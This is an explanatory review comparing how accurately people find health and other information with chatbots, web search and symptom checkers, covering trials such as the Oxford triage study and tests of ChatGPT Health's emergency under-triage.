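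The gain from highlighting is probably larger here than in ordinary use. The researchers had supplied GPT-3 with the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the hard task, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right figure. Outside the experiment, a model may repeat its mistake, or make it with high confidence, which triggers no warning. Even with highlighting, the LLM users fell well short of the 93% that web searchers reached in the first experiment, although the comparison is loose because the models were different.

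### Finding health services in Queensland

In an Australian study, accuracy was about the same with Google as with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that searches the web, and people preferred Google. Simmich (2025), in *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation*, randomly assigned 97 adults in Queensland to one of the two tools. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they worked through five scenarios about people in rural or regional areas who needed a health service or a subsidy, such as a man who uses a wheelchair and wants to know whether he qualifies for help with travel costs.

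| Task | Copilot | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Telehealth physiotherapy clinics found, out of 2 | 1.47 | 1.40 |
| Aged care providers found, out of 2 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| Named the service that handles aged care applications | 84% | 58% |
| Criteria listed for the mobility allowance, out of 6 | 4.67 | 3.43 |
| Gave a correct helpline number | 64% | 79% |
| Found the nearby mental health centre | 53% | 69% |
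| Identified the right travel subsidy | 86% | 80% |
| Gave correct contact details for the subsidy agency | 40% | 50% |

The Copilot group averaged 68.2% over the eight tasks and the Google group 65.9%. The Copilot group was clearly ahead on two tasks, the aged care service and the mobility allowance criteria. The Google group scored higher on the three tasks that asked for a phone number, an address or contact details, but none of those differences is large enough to rule out chance.

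The sample is too small to show that the tools are equally good. For the helpline number, the 95% interval runs from a 33-point lead for Google to a 3-point lead for Copilot. Ruling out a five-point loss in accuracy on a single right-or-wrong task at this level of accuracy would take about 1,400 people per group, by the formula for non-inferiority tests.

The scoring is a more serious problem, because participants earned points for correct information and lost none for incorrect information. Someone who listed four real criteria and three invented ones scored the same as someone who listed only the four real ones. This probably helped Copilot, whose users could paste its replies into the answer box. Their answers had a median length of 158 characters, against 65 for the Google group, and Simmich acknowledges that longer answers had more chances to include something correct. The scores therefore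 measure how often people obtained the right information, but not how much wrong information came with it.

The choice of chatbot also worked against the AI side. Simmich picked Copilot because it was free and needed no account, but all the subscription tools were substantially more accurate in a trial run. People using Copilot scored about ten points higher than Copilot had in the trial run, when Simmich pasted in the questions. They may have rephrased their questions or checked the linked pages, unlike the LLM group in the SUV experiment, although the trial run consisted of only three attempts.

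On a nine-point scale, Copilot users were 0.87 points less willing to adopt their tool than Google users. They also expected it to improve their lives less and rated it about a point harder to learn. The two groups saw about the same value in their tools. Familiarity may explain much of Google's advantage, because most people have used Google for years and the Queensland participants knew which product they had. The SUV experiment, by contrast, hid the names of both tools. Simmich did not ask how well participants already knew either product, so the study can't show how much familiarity mattered.

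A company that chose by user preference alone would have switched to the LLM tool in the SUV experiment, where it led people into a serious error, and kept Google in the Queensland experiment, where Copilot was about as accurate.

### Health questions without human users

Researchers can test far more questions without human participants. *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada, 2024) tested four search engines (Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo) and seven language models on 150 yes/no questions, such as whether evening primrose oil can help treat eczema. The correct answers came from medical consensus. For the search engines, software collected the top 20 results, picked out the relevant passages, and had GPT-3 decide whether each passage answered "yes", "no" or neither.

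The search engines were right on 50 to 70% of the questions and the models on about 80%. Much of that gap comes from counting a page that gave no clear answer as a failure. Among search results that gave an answer, 80 to 90% were right. A person would skip a page that didn't address the question, so 80 to 90% is closer to what a searcher experiences. *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions* repeats the first comparison without this qualification.

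Fernández-Pichel and colleagues simulated two kinds of search user, both of whom skipped pages without answers. The "lazy" user read down the list and accepted the first clear answer, while the "diligent" user took the majority view of three answers. Both did worse overall than the models, and the diligent user did no better than the lazy one.

The models' accuracy varied around the average, depending on whether the prompt contained only the question or also some context about who was asking. For some models, it fell from 90% to 75% or lower. Even with the prompt that worked best overall, GPT-4 got only 68% on one set of 50 questions.

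Giving the models passages from Google's results, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, helped the weaker ones most. One older model, text-davinci-002, rose from 36% to more than 70% on one set of questions. But on questions about COVID-19, four of the five models tested did worse with the extra passages, and most of the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Models hardly ever failed when given three correct passages, but their accuracy dropped sharply when all three were wrong.

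A test of this kind leaves out how people use the tool. Real users word their own questions, and in the SUV experiment the wording often decided whether the reply was right. They also choose which results to open. In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) gave people ordinary search results for three medical questions and found that results answering "yes" were about twice as common as those answering "no". When people first clicked on a result that gave only one answer, that answer was "yes" 97% of the time. The simulated users had no such bias, so the test may overstate how well search engines work for real people. It may also overstate how well the models work, since it doesn't show whether people would ask the right question or act on a correct reply. A University of Oxford trial examined how people use the models when deciding where to seek medical care.

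Automated tests are better suited to questions about sources. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, sent 55,936 queries to six AI search engines and to Google and Bing. The AI engines cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while Google and Bing listed 10.3, and the AI engines' sources were no more credible. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) analysed 2.8 million search results and found that AI search linked to significantly fewer highly credible sources than traditional search.

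### Experiments published in 2026

Several newer experiments use stronger models, and some of them favour generative search. The largest, *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), covers 37,561 readers who used the search on the Washington Post's website in October and early November 2024. About 26,600 saw the usual results, and about 10,900 also saw an AI answer above them that cited up to five articles. Both groups searched the same articles with the same retrieval system. The study concludes that generative search made readers' collective attention more diverse and raised their consumption of shared information. The two groups differed slightly before they searched, but adjusting for this barely changed the estimates. The experiment is strong evidence about what people read, but it doesn't show what would happen if an AI answer replaced the usual results, because it only added one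 to them.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT (2026)* reports that students who used ChatGPT with GPT-4.5 performed better but retained less than students who had Google with its AI features turned off.

In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) asked people to spend eight days learning about nutrition and meal planning with either ChatGPT or Google. The Google group added a code to each search to remove the AI Overview. On a knowledge test afterwards, the ChatGPT group did worse on average than the Google group, especially on questions that required applying or evaluating what they had learned. In their diaries, ChatGPT users described having less control over what they found because the chatbot selected much of it.

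In two experiments, researchers made the AI give wrong answers on purpose to see whether people would notice. Bink and colleagues placed an AI Overview, written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, above the search results, and instructed the model to give the wrong answer when someone asked the medical question directly. Of the people who had only links, 65.9% answered correctly, against 43.2% of those who also had the Overview. Both groups were about equally confident, at 5.3 on a seven-point scale. Like the SUV experiment, this one measures the harm a wrong answer does but not how often wrong answers appear.

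Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people a chatbot that answered three of six questions correctly and let them use any other source they liked. Many still accepted wrong answers, especially from a version of the chatbot with a warmer tone. People who consulted another AI source were more accurate, but people who used web search were not. Participants chose whether and where to check, so those who consulted a second AI may have differed from the others in other ways. Even so, the result counts against the assumption that web search is always the better way to check a chatbot.

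The experiment with the most recent models compared a chatbot with a website's own search page. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026) asked 362 people in New York and New Jersey to choose an event from a catalogue of about 4,000 on Ticketmaster, a ticket seller. One group had drop-down filters and a keyword box, a second had only a chatbot, and a third had both. The chatbot wrote its replies with GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026.

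This task has no right answer, so Allu and Kagan measured how much people valued the event they chose. Participants chose between the ticket and a series of cash amounts, and one in 20 received what they picked, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. The average value was $24.97 with the chatbot alone, $27.93 with filters and $30.44 with both. The difference between the chatbot and filters could be due to chance, but the difference between the chatbot and the combined version is unlikely to be. Chatbot users also took longer (3.6 minutes, against 2.8 with filters) and were less satisfied with both the search and the event. Having both tools was not measurably better than having filters alone.

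Among people browsing with nothing particular in mind, those using the chatbot valued their choice $15.89 less than similar people using filters did. People looking for a specific artist or team did equally well with either. Chatbot users had to guess what the catalogue contained, which a filter menu would have shown them. They searched fewer types of event and asked more often for things the catalogue lacked, such as food events. They also spent 37% of their time typing and waiting, compared with 3% for people using filters.

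The three models produced indistinguishable results, and Allu and Kagan take this as a reason for companies to spend on design instead of better models. Their set-up supports a narrower conclusion, because a separate system picked the events and the newer models changed only the wording of the reply. A strong model might have done better if it had run the search itself or asked what kind of evening the user wanted.

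In this experiment, people's ratings mostly agreed with the money they put on their choices, probably because the goal was to find something they would enjoy. Success on factual questions is harder for companies to measure from ratings or behaviour. Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) describe this problem at Microsoft in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*. Someone who leaves a results page without clicking may have found the answer or given up. They built a measure of how often a search session succeeds and compared it with how often people came back to search again. The two measures agreed in seven of 12 experiments, disagreed in one and gave no clear result in the other four.

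Return visits show whether people are satisfied, but people can be satisfied with a wrong answer. In the SUV experiment, 30 people asked one question and then made their choice, 23 of them after a wrong answer and seven after a right one. A log of their clicks and visits would not distinguish the two groups.

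## The Oxford trial of chatbots for people deciding where to seek care

When Fernández-Pichel and colleagues put health questions directly to language models, the models did better than simulated search users. Someone who feels ill has a harder task, because they must choose which symptoms to mention and then decide how to act on the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave that whole task to 1,298 adults in the UK in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). Their trial, led from the University of Oxford, tested chatbots for *triage*, deciding how urgently a patient needs care and where. People already use chatbots this way. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a survey by KFF, a US health research organisation, in which 41% of people who get health information from AI said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

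### Ten written cases and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten *vignettes*, short patient cases ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Each described the patient's symptoms, daily life and medical history. The doctors included irrelevant details so that readers had to work out what mattered, as they would in real life. They revised the cases until all three agreed on the right level of care from five options: self-care, a routine appointment with a GP (family doctor), urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance.

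Four other doctors, who did not know the agreed answers, then listed the conditions that could plausibly explain each case. The researchers combined these lists into an answer key.

Each participant worked through up to two cases, imagining that they were the patient. They chose a level of care and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups and collected 600 responses from each. Three groups had a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. Command R+ searches the web before it replies. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of them used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. AI summaries were still uncommon in search results during the trial, which ran between August and October 2024.

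The trial therefore compared chatbots with people's usual habits rather than with a specific product. This comparison is sensible for a health service considering a chatbot as the first point of contact, because it reflects what patients would do without one.

### What the models and the people got right

To test the chatbots by themselves, Bean and colleagues gave each model the full text of every case 60 times and asked it the same two questions as the participants. On average the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%, much better than people using the same models.

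| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition came up in the chat | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person named a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Person chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

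The control group was better than the chatbot users at naming relevant conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of naming at least one (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). Even so, the odds ratio and the chatbot users' scores imply that people using their usual sources named a relevant condition at most about 48% of the time. The control group was also more likely to name the serious "red flag" conditions on the doctors' lists.

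The four groups did about equally well at choosing the right level of care. Across all groups, 43% of choices were correct, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. All four groups tended towards *under-triage*, choosing less urgent care than the case needed.

The second result matters more to patients, because the level of care determines where they end up. The measured differences from the control group were about two percentage points or less, but with 600 responses per group, the 95% interval extends five to six points either side. Any of the three chatbots could therefore be a few points better or worse than people's usual sources. By the formula for non-inferiority tests, ruling out a loss of five points would take about 1,500 responses per group.

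GPT-4o users were nevertheless more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes, but users of the other two chatbots were not. A health service that chose a chatbot by what patients would recommend could have picked GPT-4o based on this trial, even though GPT-4o gave its users no measurable advantage.

### Where the right answers got lost

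The table shows that relevant conditions were lost at two stages. The models almost always named a relevant condition when given the full case, but did so only about 69% of the time when people described the case in their own words. The second loss was larger, with people leaving the relevant condition out of their answer in roughly half of the chats in which one came up.

The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were on the doctors' lists. Of the conditions that people put in their final answers, 38.7% were on those lists, so people would have done almost as well by picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

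In the SUV experiment, people who got one reply from the chatbot followed it whether it was right or wrong, so they were as accurate as the chatbot. The Oxford participants did worse than their chatbot, probably because it gave them several possibilities to choose between instead of one number to copy.

To find out what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each pairing of model and case. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. One person with the gallstones case did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In seven of the 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either because the model asked or on their own.

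The models also made mistakes. In two chats, the model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the person gave more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. In one conversation, a model recommended that someone in the UK call a partial US phone number and Australia's emergency number.

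Two people with the same case, a *subarachnoid haemorrhage* (bleeding around the brain), got different advice from GPT-4o. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache came on suddenly. According to the New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), GPT-4o advised that person to go to the emergency room and the other to rest in a dark, quiet room and consider a painkiller. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean told the newspaper.

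The word matters medically because a sudden onset is a classic sign of this kind of bleeding. But the symptoms both people described can also point to meningitis, so the first person needed urgent care, or at least to be asked how the headache began. A doctor would have asked, but GPT-4o gave the wrong answer without asking.

Other problems came from the way people used the tool. Several asked mostly closed questions, such as whether stress could be causing the symptoms, which limited how useful the model's replies could be. One person explained a choice by saying that the AI seemed confident. In one of the successful conversations, the user noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms of kidney stones, corrected it and reached the right answer. Thirty transcripts can show what kinds of failure occur, but they can't establish how often each kind occurs.

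The trial doesn't establish why people using a search engine or the NHS website named conditions more successfully than those using a chatbot. One plausible reason is that someone reading a web page about gallstones can compare the listed symptoms with everything they know about the case, whereas a chatbot must make the comparison using only what the person thought to type.

Part of the gap between the models and their users may also come from the scoring. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, and did not deduct for wrong ones. People named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that replies at length has more chances to include a right one. The question about level of care allowed only one choice, so it gives a cleaner comparison. The gap there was smaller, and Llama 3's lead over its users could be due to chance.

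Bean and colleagues cite two studies with similar results among professionals. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it. In the other, doctors using a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one. In both, the AI alone did better than the people using it.

### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Developers usually test medical chatbots with exam questions, and sometimes with a second AI model that plays the patient. Bean and colleagues checked whether either method would have revealed the problem in advance.

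The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same ten conditions from MedQA, a widely used set drawn from medical licensing exams. The models mostly reached the 60% pass mark. But in several instances, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching case right. Scores on the exam questions were largely uncorrelated with how people did.

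The researchers also ran 300 conversations in which GPT-4o read a case, played the patient and consulted one of the three chatbots. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much better than real people. Their results also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 pairings of chatbot and case, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. When simulated patients chose the right level of care ten percentage points more often in one case than in another, real people did so only two or three points more often. There was no such relationship for naming conditions.

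With ten cases per model, these correlations are imprecise, and a better simulator might do better. Even so, both methods overestimated how well people would do, and neither reliably showed which cases would cause trouble. A developer relying on them would not have learned that the chatbots gave people no advantage over a search engine and the NHS website.

### Limits of the trial

The participants were not ill. They were paid £2.25 to read about someone else's symptoms, without the fear or pain that might make a real patient more careful or less able to think. It is hard to say which way this skewed the results. Real patients can answer follow-up questions that the written case doesn't cover, but they have to notice their own symptoms instead of reading a list of them. The cases also described common conditions, which people may recognise without help. Bean and colleagues accept that results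 might differ for rare conditions or unusual symptoms, where a chatbot's wider knowledge could help more.

In the control group, some people searched the web, some went straight to a website, and some relied on what they already knew. The trial can show that giving people a chatbot was no better than letting them choose their own method, but because the group was mixed, it can't show that web search is better than a chatbot. Separating the effect of online tools from that of prior knowledge would require either a group with no tool or a record of what each person thought before using one.

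Bean and colleagues put the finding more strongly on their website, writing that people are better off using online searches or their own judgement. The trial supports this for naming conditions, but for choosing care it supports only the weaker claim that the chatbots didn't measurably help.

### Whether the result holds for newer models

The trial tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which were already dated when the paper appeared in February 2026, and the strongest chatbots of late 2026 are far more capable. But in *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, published by Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, a GP on the research team writes that studies of triage with newer models suggest the same problems remain.

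There are good arguments for and against expecting newer models to do better. In 2024 the models could already name a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, so lack of medical knowledge was not the main problem, and more knowledge helps little if people leave out the important symptom. But the models alone chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. A newer model might also be better at asking questions and at stating one clear recommendation.

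The evidence on how well chatbots ask questions is mixed. In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues sent vague opening messages from four written cases to three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, 2026). In nine of 12 runs, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In one case, the patient reported throwing up and suspected food poisoning, but had diabetes and had skipped an insulin dose, which can lead to a life-threatening emergency. None of the three models asked about long-term illness or regular medication in its first reply. When the opening message was "chest hurt", however, all three began with emergency warning signs and questions, so the risk seems greatest when a serious problem sounds minor.

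Hua and colleagues then added a short instruction telling the models to ask about urgency before giving advice. Premature home-care advice fell from nine runs to none. But only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication at the start, so the instruction changed the order of the conversation more reliably than its content. The patients' messages were scripted or simulated, and each case ran once per model and condition, so the study provides little evidence of how often real people would be misled.

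*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study at Google, used real symptoms. It randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to five versions of a chatbot based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user before making their final suggestions. Among users who later reported a diagnosis from a clinician, the interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate. A chatbot was counted as correct if that diagnosis was among its top five suggestions.

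That result is encouraging about the first problem in the Oxford trial, where people left out important symptoms. It does not address the second problem, how users interpret the chatbot's answers, because the researchers scored only the chatbot's list. Every group used AI, so the study cannot show a gain over a search engine. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) also lacks a non-AI comparison, because its control group used another chatbot.

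Another difficulty with testing newer models without human users is that the form of the question affects the score. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) argue this in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* by comparing exam-style prompts with messages written as a patient would write them.

The trial closest to a repeat of the Oxford one took place in China. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is Huazhong University of Science and Technology's registration of the trial, in which 6,360 participants used either a DeepSeek chatbot (v3 or r1) or an ordinary search engine. The full record, reproduced on the clinical trial tracking website Syfrah (2025), describes a design that improves on Oxford's in several ways. It used 48 cases instead of ten, with 12 for each of four levels of care, and the search group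 could not use a named chatbot. The most useful change is that every participant made a first guess without any tool and a second with one, so the researchers can separate what people already knew from what the tool added.

If the two groups were equal in size, the 95% interval for a difference in triage accuracy would be about ±2.5 points, less than half as wide as in the Oxford trial.

The trial's rule for excluding people who finished implausibly fast could also favour the chatbot. The limit was three minutes for the search group and six minutes for the chatbot group. If people who rush also do worse, the stricter limit removes more weak answers from the chatbot group. The trial ended in July 2025, but the team did not submit the registration until November, more than four months after the last participant had finished, so the registration is not proof that they chose their measures in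 advance. The team does not appear to have published its results.

As of December 2026, no published trial has compared newer models with non-AI sources for members of the public deciding where to seek care. The Oxford result has been neither repeated nor overturned. It would be risky to assume either that it still applies to the best current chatbots or that better models have solved the problem.

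Repeating the trial would be cheap by the standards of medical research. Bean and colleagues collected their 2,400 responses in under eight weeks and paid the 1,298 participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total. The paper came out almost 16 months after the last response. A company that ran the same test before launch would not have to wait for a journal, and could test the model it was about to release. Bean and colleagues recommend that developers and regulators test chatbots with human users before they are deployed in healthcare.

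## ChatGPT Health, symptom checkers and the missing head-to-head test

People in the Oxford trial's control group could look up symptoms however they liked, but some health services offer software made for this. A *symptom checker* is a website or app that asks about symptoms, advises whether, where and how soon to seek care, and often lists possible causes. England's National Health Service has run one, NHS 111 online, since 2017. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a generative system that does much the same job and, according to Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026), also lets people upload their medical records.

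One team of researchers reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged half of the emergencies in its test. Another team replied that much of this figure came from the test's design. Neither team ran a symptom checker on the same cases, so their work can't show whether ChatGPT Health is better or worse than the tool it could replace.

### How each kind of tool reaches its advice

A rule-based symptom checker works through fixed questions, and each answer determines the next. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* (Ilicki, Edman and colleagues, 2025) describes one that most Swedish regions use. Its rules come from the protocol that nurses follow on 1177, Sweden's health advice line. For example, someone with a cough and a heavy chest must say whether breathing is difficult at rest, when walking, during minor activity or during normal activity,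 and the urgency of the advice depends on the answer. The tool gives one of five levels of urgency, from seeking care at once to self-care at home. It is deterministic, and its makers can trace its advice to the rule responsible.

Answering a symptom checker's questions takes time. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025) tested NHS 111 online, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini on the same ten cases. NHS 111 online flagged three emergencies on its opening page and needed eight to 22 questions for each of the other seven cases. Across all ten cases, ChatGPT asked one follow-up question and Gemini asked none.

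A chatbot works from the user's own description rather than a list of questions, and composes its reply piece by piece using patterns from its training text. It can respond to a detail that no rule-writer foresaw, but nothing makes it ask about a danger sign the user has left out. CARE-Bench tested 11 models on cases in which the patient reveals information in stages. When the right step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of replies did so, even though the researchers had told the models to be brief, safe and focused on what to do next.

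Symptom checkers and generative AI tools are also starting to merge. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* describes a shift from tools based on branching rules towards ones that include generative AI.

### ChatGPT Health on 60 written cases

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, began testing ChatGPT Health two days after its launch. They wrote 60 vignettes from 30 scenarios, giving each scenario one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as blood tests. They tested each vignette under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as poor insurance. This produced 960 responses.

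Three doctors had agreed on the right answer to each vignette, using a four-step scale: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. For half the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring steps. The headline results come from the other half, which had one right answer each.

ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the urgency scale, with 93% of responses correct for cases that could wait weeks and 77% for those that needed a doctor within two days. It did much worse at the ends. It under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), each time advising a visit within 24 to 48 hours. It also *over-triaged* non-urgent cases in 83 of 128 responses (65%), advising more care than the cases needed. Most of these responses would have led to an unnecessary appointment, but none sent the patient to an emergency department.

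The 52% is based on 64 responses to just four emergency vignettes, which covered two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. One of the tool's explanations mentioned that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of failing breathing, but played this down because he could still speak in full sentences. The other five errors all came from the version of the ketoacidosis case that included blood tests. The results were only mildly abnormal, and some of the tool's explanations treated them as reassuring.

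The team also tried four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure measures how often the tool would miss a real emergency, since that depends on what share of real emergencies resemble the asthma case rather than the textbook ones.

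The tool over-triaged non-urgent cases in 95% of its responses without test results and 34% with them. The higher figure is closer to ordinary use, because most people asking about a sore throat at home have no laboratory results to type in.

A comment from a friend or relative could also change the advice. In the borderline cases, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses with such a comment and 3.3% of those without, although nearly all the shifted advice was still acceptable.

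The tool's crisis banner, which links to a suicide helpline, was less dependable. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the team added normal test results.

Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, quoted OpenAI's response that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company keeps updating the model.

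### How the answer format changed the result

The test's instructions differed from ordinary use. They told ChatGPT Health to pick one of four letters, rely only on the information in the message, and choose even if it would normally ask a question first. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, a revision of their earlier paper, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how these instructions affected the score.

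Their first experiment tested five newer general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 17 scenarios that language models had written under a doctor's direction. The models answered 1,275 exam-style prompts with the original restrictions and 850 messages written as a patient might write them, without restrictions. Two AI judges converted the answers to the patient-style messages into the four-step scale. Accuracy on matched cases was 63.6% in the exam style and 70.1% in the patient style, a gain of 6.4 points before rounding.

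In the asthma case, three models did much worse when they had to choose a letter. When asked for a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in four of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in six and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they answered in their own words, all three recommended emergency care in every run. The two Claude models got every run right in both formats, yet they had the largest overall gains from patient-style messages, so the forced letter can't fully explain the 6.4 points.

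The first experiment had changed several things at once and had not used the original vignettes. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which they gave six models the basic version of each of the 60 original vignettes and varied the wording and the answer format separately.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
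|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Own words | 80.6% | 35% |
| As a patient would write it | Own words | 78.7% | 50% |
| As a patient would write it | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |

This time the models did worst when prompts were worded as a patient would write them and answers were free-form. Requiring the models to answer with a letter improved their performance in that format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore dropped their earlier, broader claim that natural conversation restores the models' performance.

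Much of the 50% seems to come from how the answers were scored. When the judges rated an answer to an emergency case as too low, they always recorded it as "within 24 to 48 hours". But many of these answers had told the patient to be seen that same day, and to go to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high or they couldn't take one. The four-step scale has no category for such conditional advice. Across all the free-text answers, 60% made more urgent care depend on something the patient still had to check or report.

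Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health, which was already on sale to the public, gave advice that three doctors considered too slow for an asthma attack nearly every time in one prompt format. This does not establish that it misses half of emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that the measured rate of missed emergencies can vary between 17% and 50% for the same models on the same four cases, depending on the format. Some of that variation may reflect real changes in the advice, because each format produced fresh answers. Their study also cannot show that ChatGPT Health is safe, since OpenAI did not offer it in their region and they never tested it.

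The most consistent error was on the asthma case without test results, which all six models tended to under-triage in every format. But the doctor who reviewed answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues thought that advice to see a doctor within a day or two was appropriate for this case. Doctors therefore disagree about whether this is an error, and settling the question would take a panel of more than three or four doctors.

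Studies of newer chatbots on other conditions give lower rates of under-triage. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports under-triage in 5.5% of emergency trials (95% interval 1.8% to 15.9%). In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%.

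### Why the choice of incumbent decides the verdict

An under-triage rate means little without the rate for whatever people would otherwise use. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies of how accurately people and tools choose a level of care. Average accuracy ranged from 26% to 88% across studies of symptom checkers, 58% to 70% for language models, and 47% to 62% for people without medical training or help. The language models were mostly of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generation.

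ChatGPT Health chose the right answer in 318 (66%) of the 480 responses for which there was a single right answer. That is higher than the accuracy in any study of unaided laypeople in the review. Among symptom checkers, K Health averaged 21.5%, NHS 111 online averaged 66% across studies, and Doctorlink scored 90% in the one study that included it. A company could therefore truthfully report a large improvement, no change or a large decline, depending on which symptom checker it used for comparison.

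Comparisons like these are rough because the studies used different cases. The symptom checker Symptomate scored 11.5% in one study and 77.8% in another. Many studies follow a 2015 audit, described in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, in which a researcher typed 45 vignettes into each checker: 15 emergencies, 15 cases for an ordinary doctor's visit and 15 for self-care. Real users' cases don't split evenly among these categories, and the review's averages show how much the mix of cases matters.

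| Care the case needed | Symptom checkers correct | Language models correct | Laypeople correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Doctor's visit, not an emergency | 69.7% | 94.1% | 70.8% |
| Self-care | 42.1% | 10.8% | 35.6% |

If 80% of users need an ordinary doctor's visit, 10% emergency care and 10% self-care, these averages would give language models a score of 83%, and checkers and laypeople 67% each. If instead 35% need a visit, 5% emergency care and 60% self-care, language models would score 43%, checkers 53% and laypeople 50%. The older models nearly always recommended seeing a doctor, which is a good strategy only if most users need one.

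Many symptom checkers also over-triage. *Symptom checkers* (Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the checkers advised professional care in about 85% of episodes. If 20% of users need that care and the checker identifies 90% of them, it correctly reassures only 16% of the people who could have stayed at home. ChatGPT Health's 65% over-triage rate is poor in absolute terms, but existing symptom checkers might do no better.

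The emergency figures also depend on which cases are compared. Symptom checkers identified 74.5% of emergencies on average. ChatGPT Health identified 48% on the four main vignettes and 83% with the textbook emergencies included. Only a test on identical cases could show which tool misses more emergencies.

### The few direct tests

Kopka and colleagues list two small studies that gave symptom checkers and language models the same cases. One entered the symptoms of 37 emergency-department patients into two checkers and two language models. The other tested 12 checkers, five models and 198 laypeople on 45 real cases from people who had asked online whether they needed care. Both studies predate the current generation of chatbots.

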